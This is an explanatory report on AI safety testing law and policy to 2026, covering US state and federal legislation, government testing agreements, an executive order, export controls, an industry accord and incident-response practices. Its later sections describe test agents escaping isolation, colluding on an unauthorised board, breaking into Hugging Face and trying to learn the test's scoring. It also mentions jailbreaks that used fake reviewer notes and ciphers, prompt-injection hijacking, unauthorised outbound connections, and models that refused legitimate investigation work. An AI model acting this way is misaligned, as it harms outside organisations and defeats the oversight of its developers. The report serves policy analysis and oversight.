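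New York's law now covers the same models as California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says the largest developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, as in California. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones.

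The RAISE Act does not require a particular test either, but a new office in New York's financial regulator will have the power to write rules. The office could ask developers for more detail about their testing without new legislation. California, by contrast, dropped a proposal to let its attorney general adjust the definition of a developer in its own law.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that goes further on verification than either state. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have outside auditors examine each large developer twice a year. The auditors would have to be federally licensed and independent of the AI industry. They would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records.

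An auditor would check whether the developer follows its published framework and whether the framework is good enough, which SB 53 leaves open. The standard for a good enough framework is that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to apply because the draft contains no method for weighing the two. If a model sped up drug discovery but slightly raised the chance of an epidemic, the auditor would have to weigh the patients it might save against the deaths it might cause.

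Under the draft, organisations applying for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the director of the federal testing centre at NIST would decide whether these were adequate. The director would also set minimum requirements for audits, taking existing standards and best practices into account. NIST's voluntary documents would be an obvious source for these requirements, so an auditor might require tests that a developer can now skip.

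A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a company that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million. Auditors would be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had approved caused a catastrophe. This immunity might persuade more organisations to become auditors, but it would also give them less reason to be thorough. Their main remaining reason would be the threat of losing their licence.

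The draft's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, and the July break-in would almost certainly qualify. Developers would have 15 days to report such an incident to the federal centre.

In exchange, states could no longer enforce laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. This would threaten at least parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although states could still regulate what happens after a model's release. Both the audits and the limit on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers that waited until the first deadline, a year after the law passed, would have time for only four or five rounds of audits.

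In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

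*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

### Six points of comparison

The guidelines and laws differ much more in who can check a developer's work and in the penalties for violations than in how precisely they specify tests.

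| | NIST's guidelines | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any developer that chooses to follow them | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly companies with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Mainly companies above the same two thresholds |
| What developers must test | Nothing, though NIST recommends many tests | Systemic risks, partly through attacks; the Code names four | No particular test | No fixed test; auditors propose methods for approval |
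| Who checks | Nobody, unless the developer invites someone | The AI Office, and outside evaluators under the Code | State officials | Licensed auditors, then federal officials |
| What becomes public | Whatever the developer chooses | Little under the Act; some summaries under the Code | The framework and a report on each model | The framework, model reports and summaries of audit findings |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day |
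| How the text can change | NIST can revise it at any time | The Commission can adjust the threshold and approve a new Code; changing the duties takes legislation | By legislation in California; New York's regulator can add rules | The Commerce Department could make rules for three years |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a single $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of that revenue and might cost less than delaying a profitable model by a day. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect a decision about whether to delay. But the American laws require developers to publish more, so outsiders are more likely to notice when a developer has broken a commitment.

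### Arguments for guidance and for law

Voluntary guidance can keep up with new attacks. MITRE now updates its catalogue every month, and no legislature could amend a law that often. If a 2023 law had required models to reach a set score on a popular benchmark, most new models would now pass, so regulators would learn almost nothing from the result.

Methods for testing models are also immature. Companies that face no penalty are freer to try an unproven method and publish a failure. Under a detailed statute, their lawyers might prefer whichever test was easiest to defend in court.

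Voluntary guidance can be slow to finalize, and NIST's guideline on misuse was still a draft in March 2026. It also cannot make an unwilling developer test its models. A company that spends a month on red-teaming may lose customers to one that skips it. A law can remove that disadvantage if it covers both companies.

Law also makes it possible to check companies' claims. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Outside researchers could not have obtained the larger figure without the company's cooperation.

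Testing methods are still immature, which is a good reason to keep specific tests and pass marks out of statutes, but a weak one for letting developers decide whether to test or keep their records from everyone else. The EU has come closest to separating the question of whether developers must test from how they should do it. It makes testing compulsory and puts the methods in a code that it can replace.

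### How guidance can acquire legal force

A legislature can give voluntary guidance legal weight without making it compulsory, as Texas did in its AI law, in force since January 2026. A company accused of breaking that law has a defence if it discovered the violation through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile.

Contracts can go further and make voluntary guidance binding. The Defense Department did this for many of its suppliers by putting SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, into their contracts. A hospital could similarly require the coding company to follow AI 800-1 and use an independent red team, and could sue for breach of contract if the company didn't. A supplier to the federal government that knowingly lies about complying with such terms to get paid can owe three times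 the government's losses. A buyer would need to word the contract carefully, because most of NIST's recommendations allow alternatives.

Developers can also make binding commitments in agreements with regulators. OpenAI signed one with California in 2025 when it changed its corporate structure. Its security commitments include an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

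In a negligence case, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Both sides can use common practice or published guidance as evidence, but neither kind of evidence is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, barges sank in a storm after the tugs towing them missed weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. The court found the tugs' owners at fault even though many in the industry did not carry such radios. A developer could likewise be found negligent despite doing what its competitors do, and a claimant could cite a NIST recommendation that the developer had ignored.

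Some plaintiffs are already trying to hold OpenAI to a standard of care or to its own promises. Florida accuses the company of deceptive marketing and of breaching its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a Hawaii case wants a court to pause OpenAI's products in the state until the company carries out measures it has said are needed. One of these is devoting 20 per cent of its resources to alignment and safety research, which OpenAI pledged to do before abandoning the pledge.

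### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws that long predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law concerns interference with rights a community shares.

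In the complaint's introduction, Bonta relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. He does not cite SB 53, NIST or any voluntary testing standard there. He alleges that the assurances were misleading, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

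OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Even if other laboratories have the same problem, that would not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about how it was handling the problem.

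For the nuisance claim, Bonta would also need to persuade the court that testing the models in this way was unreasonable. An outside standard could help, but AI 800-1 is a poor fit because it covers deliberate misuse of a model, not accidents. The same mismatch would weaken OpenAI's defence if it cited its compliance with the guideline.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each entity would owe $200,000. If it counted each of a million misled customers, each entity could owe $2.5 billion. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring it to change how it tests models. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but could be far more specific than SB 53.

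The draft federal act would probably still allow this kind of case, because it preserves state laws of general application. A developer could reduce the risk of a deception claim by promising less about its testing, though it would still have to publish whatever SB 53 requires. Promising less would not protect it from the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger its tests posed to other people.

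## US government testing by agreement, 2024 to 2026

No federal law requires developers to let the US government test their models, and Congress has not passed the bills that would change this. Since 2024, government testers have therefore depended on agreements with developers, except when testing models that anyone can download.

### The first agreements

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST did not mention any power to delay a release, so a company could release a model despite a worrying report.

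The two institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The US testers tried public jailbreaks and in most cases got past the model's built-in safeguards. In December, the institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models solved. Anthropic could work on the weakness to jailbreaks, but o1's skill at cryptography was one that some of OpenAI's customers would welcome.

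In January 2025, the US institute published tests of how easily hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent. The researcher who got a refund from the furniture retailer's assistant used this kind of attack. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack in an existing test set worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest new attack, which red-teamers had designed for that agent, worked 81 per cent of the time. A developer that ran only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated how easily the agent could be hijacked.

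### A new name and mandate

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but CAISI continued to test models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

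In September 2025, both companies described flaws they had fixed after this testing. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. At first, other protections seemed to make the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

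Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its filters against dangerous biological requests. The testers got past the filters by adding false notes claiming that a person had already reviewed the conversation, and by disguising harmful requests with ciphers. They also found a universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

The OpenAI case is good evidence for Sinha and colleagues' argument that AI red teams need conventional security skills. A team that looked only at the model would have missed the two software flaws, and a conventional security team might have dismissed them as harmless. But both companies chose what to publish, so their accounts do not show how many flaws the testers reported or whether any remained unfixed.

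On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that the department had ousted the AI researcher Collin Burns in April, four days after he became CAISI's director, and that CAISI still had no permanent leader in August.

Publication of CAISI's model reviews also became uncertain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports of its reviews while the officials carried out a new executive order. The pause was either partial or brief, because CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna wrote in August that CAISI had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

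### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had become worried about models that were good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, especially Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the White House had dropped an earlier version two weeks before, after companies complained of overregulation. The requested period of access before a model's public release fell from 90 days in an outline of that version to a maximum of 30 in the signed order.

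Under the order, a company that releases a major model every three months would have one under government review for at most about a third of the time, whereas under the 90-day plan it would always have had one under review.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
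2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
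4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the model goes to these partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A small bank or rural hospital could use that time to look for security flaws in its own network before criminals had the same tool.

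CAISI's role is less prominent than under the earlier agreements. The agencies that develop the benchmarks consult the commerce secretary, who works through NIST's director, but the NSA's director decides which models the order covers. Classified benchmarks are harder for developers to train on, deliberately or by accident, and they do not give attackers a list of useful tasks. But few outsiders can check whether the tests measure what officials think they do.

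The benchmarks also measure what a model can do rather than what is wrong with it. If the coding company's next model could break into a well-defended network without help, the NSA's director could designate it as covered even if nobody ever got past its safeguards. A weaker model could fall below the threshold even though anyone could make it write ransomware by asking it to "convert" an old program, and the company would not learn about that jailbreak from a benchmark score.

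Government testers could still look for flaws in the models during the 30 days, as CAISI did in 2025, but the order does not require them to. A separate section directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary software and the distribution of repairs.

### What "voluntary" means in the order

Companies face no penalty for staying out. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. They see the order as a continuation of the Biden administration's 2023 commitments, with more emphasis on cybersecurity, and think it could become a basis for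 heavier federal oversight. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces".

The order also provides that nothing in its section on advanced models "shall be construed to authorize" a requirement for licences or advance approval for AI products. Defense One describes this clause as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements, but it only prevents officials from using that section to do so. They keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

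### Export controls over a jailbreak

On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The clearest official account is a letter of 3 August from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose it at the time. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

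The department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June. One report says it lifted them after a deal on jailbreak filters, but gives the date as 1 July, a day too late. The deal is harder to confirm, because the senators say only that the department and Anthropic negotiated out of public view. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that the government worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" before the models returned. This would fit a change to the filters but does not establish what Anthropic agreed to.

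Other companies consulted the government that summer. On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, and released it more widely on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The episode shows how much pressure officials can put on a developer without a licensing law. Because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, neither the public nor other developers could tell how serious the finding was. If it was as narrow as officials later suggested, taking two models away from every user was out of proportion, but if it was more serious, customers had good reason to want to know more before the models came back.

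The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, vulnerabilities that a company can repair, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk. These call for different remedies. The senators also asked what the legal basis was for any changes that officials had requested from a developer under threat of export controls, how a company could appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

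The senators also worried that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access to an American model may choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but share prices can rise for many reasons.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework by its deadline. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text.

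The White House decided not to publish the framework. Many observers had expected to see the details, since the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was describing what the White House is allowed to do more than giving a reason for doing it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the order does not require publication.

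Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps secret) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product.

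Testing a nearly final version makes the results more relevant to customers. But if testers find a serious flaw 30 days or less before launch, the developer has to fix it in a hurry or postpone the launch. Testing an earlier version would give the developer more time, though some of the findings would be out of date by launch.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document. Even the companies involved therefore have to work partly from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be good enough for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House in late July to discuss the tests and his company's next models. It is much less helpful to the 200-person coding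 company, which was not at the meeting and might build a covered model without knowing it.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because anyone can use a capable open model to attack a network. Even if the framework included them, the government would struggle to review most Chinese models by agreement. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. CAISI can download and test these models without anyone's consent, but only after their release.

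In late September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). British testers had helped find the flaws that Anthropic repaired in 2025. If they have to wait for a 30-day American review, they will have less time to test before the launch, or the developer will have to delay the launch.

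### Demands to publish and proposals to check

On 1 September, the legal group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the text of the order, which leaves that decision with developers. However, the export controls in June had shown that officials could force a product off the market by other means.

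Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, structure and process. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could help the large companies shape the rules in their favour. They added that Congress needs to see the framework if it is to write a law on the same subject.

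These are good reasons to publish at least the procedure. An attacker gains little from learning who reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a company can appeal. Publishing test questions and exact thresholds is riskier, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, still found no public definition of a covered model and no public criteria for trusted partners. It is unclear whether the White House released any of this later in the year.

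The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process is responsible for catching mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that the government already funds, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure buildings and staff who can work on AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

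The proposal would make the assessors independent of the companies, but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and pays for much of their work. They would probably be good at finding technical errors in a benchmark but less able to object if officials used it to favour one company.

The Federation's second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. A power company could then see whether it qualified for early access. Publishing the criteria would reveal very little that the government needs to keep secret, and would make favouritism easier to spot.

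### Models that left their test environments

While officials were finishing the framework, developers began to disclose that their tests had harmed other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of that month, Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Mascellino explains that Anthropic's models had reached the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

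METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, and they seemed less interested in stealing the answers.

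These findings reveal a weakness in the executive order's approach. A cyber benchmark can show that a model is able to break into Hugging Face, but not whether it will do so unasked. Developers have to test for that separately, and those tests can also go wrong if the test environment has a security gap.

The break-in also exposed a drawback of strict safeguards. According to the senators' August letter, the company the agents attacked had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work.

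According to Axios, the framework gives developers no process for publicly reporting real incidents that a model causes before its release. Officials said they were still working with the industry on how to implement the framework.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control and audit:

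1. Internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company also has to make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and makes sure that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
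4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers make sense as a response to the July break-in. OpenAI says that, despite its monitoring, it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A second team whose only job was to check the monitoring might have found the fault earlier. If managers had ignored that team's warning, the board committee would have been the next safeguard.

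The 2023 commitments, the accord's forerunner, were more specific about testing models but less so about who in a company should check the work. Companies promised to red-team their major new models with help from independent experts and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Under the 2026 accord, an outside auditor examines a company's controls, which is useful but does not necessarily involve attacking the model. An auditor could confirm that the coding company runs its 300 safeguard tests before every release but fail to notice that all 300 use the same weak attack.

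The accord also has fewer signatories than the earlier commitments, with six companies rather than sixteen. Microsoft, which had signed the earlier commitments and had agreed to government testing in May, did not sign the accord.

Accounts of the accord mention no deadline, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish their findings. A company can presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. By contrast, the federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would require auditors to have a government licence.

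Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

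The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards as models improve. A public promise can have consequences even if it carries no penalty. California, for example, sued OpenAI partly over its earlier assurances about testing.

### The October practices

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents.

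NIST had begun work on AI incident management before the break-in. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May, set out a plan to add AI to the procedures that government and industry already use when computer systems fail. The October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), builds on those procedures and arranges its ten practices in five stages.

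| Stage | Practices | Connection with the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready | OpenAI's agents could communicate although they were supposed to be isolated |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop unwanted activity | METR needed records of what the agents did and how they reasoned |
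| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Anthropic reported a fourth case after its first three |
| Report | Coordinate with the organisations affected; notify the government; share information publicly | OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents, according to California |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that get around its operator's limits. The July break-in easily fits this definition. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, which makes the definition much broader than those in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Those laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. A company that followed the voluntary practices would therefore tell the government about events it could legally keep to itself.

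A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. For example, the coding company might test its model on a copy of a business network and discover that one machine has a forgotten connection to the internet. This is a near-miss if the model has not used the connection, but a control incident if the model has used it to enter a stranger's server.

The retailer's refund would be neither, because the assistant followed hidden instructions from an outsider, and the agencies count actions that result from such an attack as instructed. The practices deal with an agent that exceeds its task without an attacker's involvement, so they do not replace guidance on prompt injection.

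Most of the advice on preparation is about limiting what an agent can reach. The coding company would give the agent only the tools and information it needs for the test, run it on machines that are discarded after one use, and block every network address except those on a short list. Any traffic that has to leave the test would pass through a monitored gateway. The company would also look for ways an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unobserved, and build a quick way to shut everything down.

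The agencies recommend telling agents exactly what they may and may not do. A vague instruction can lead an agent to guess, but even a precise one is only as reliable as the model is at following it. The agencies also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes often. A thousand agents looking for a way out of a test environment can find an old fault that no employee would have noticed.

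A developer should then attack its own controls before it relies on them. People and AI systems can both do this, but the agencies would use AI systems only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. They have left some subjects for later, including how to use AI to test critical systems safely.

A company should also write criteria for recognising an incident and rating its severity, hold drills for staff, and open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Hugging Face would have benefited from such a channel in July. The agencies have left common severity scores for future work, so for now two companies may rate the same event differently, as they can with jailbreaks. The practices also include working with independent auditors and evaluators, which matches the third layer of the accord and gives those auditors a more detailed list of things to check.

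The three reporting practices fill a gap in the unpublished framework. When incidents are reported, a victim can fix the vulnerability that an agent used, the government can warn other developers whose test environments have the same fault, and the public can judge how often companies lose control of their agents. But a report may embarrass a company just before it launches a product, and a company that reports more incidents than its competitors may look more careless. Because the practices are voluntary, developers with the most to hide have the least reason to report.

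### The senators' letters

In October, two senators asked for more in a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the White House's task force on the subject, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The senators were Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

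Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the senators wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for the ability to escape from a test environment. They also wanted independent testing, new safety standards and more use of AI for defence. Testing for escapes would fill the biggest gap in the executive order, because a model's score on a hacking benchmark does not show whether it will stay inside its test environment.

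Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on 17 November, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). This time they focused less on testing models and more on protecting the software that models can attack. In October, AI had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. Governments and companies had to take sites offline for repairs. The senators pointed out that an organisation can need weeks or months to install a repair, while an attacker with AI can exploit the flaw much sooner.

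They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, including open-source ones, security companies, critical infrastructure operators and federal agencies. They want NIST to write guidance, evaluation methods and standards for AI tools that find and repair software flaws. CISA would help banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses get those tools.

The senators were also concerned about foreign models. Researchers at the AI company Cohere had reported that a Chinese model, Qwen, tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation during a security test. Cantwell and Rounds acknowledged that this does not establish that anyone designed the model to do harm. An American business could still be running such a model on its own computers, and the government's pre-release reviews would not have covered it.

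## Whether companies do what the guidance asks: the evidence to 2026

The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but companies have been making similar promises since 2023. Researchers have checked many of those promises, mostly by reading what the companies publish. They have found plenty of testing that matches the guidance but much less evidence that the guidance caused it.

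### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outside experts red-team the company's models. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent), and the whole team discussed the rest. The study used evidence up to 31 December 2024.

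The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13 per cent.

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated images and sound | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 1 | 0 |
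| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protect model parameters | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The 17 per cent average for protecting parameters includes a score of zero for Palantir, but the paper's detailed results show full marks for the company, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.

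Seven companies had published evidence of red-teaming by their own staff, and eight had published evidence of red-teaming by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every kind of risk named in the promise. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks on outside reports. Salesforce cited its bounty programme but got no marks because it did not say that the programme covered AI systems.

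The overall average slightly overstates how well the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues gave 14 companies full marks for labelling AI-generated media, though eight of them have no models that make images or sound. Without the labelling promise, the average falls to about 47 per cent. Every company also got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

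A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published no evidence, which most of the promises did not require. How strongly a zero suggests neglect depends on the promise. The 11 zeros for protecting model parameters are weak evidence of it, because companies have good reasons to keep those protections secret, since the details could help a thief. But a bounty attracts reports only if people know about it, so if researchers who looked for one could not find it, it probably did not exist or was not working.

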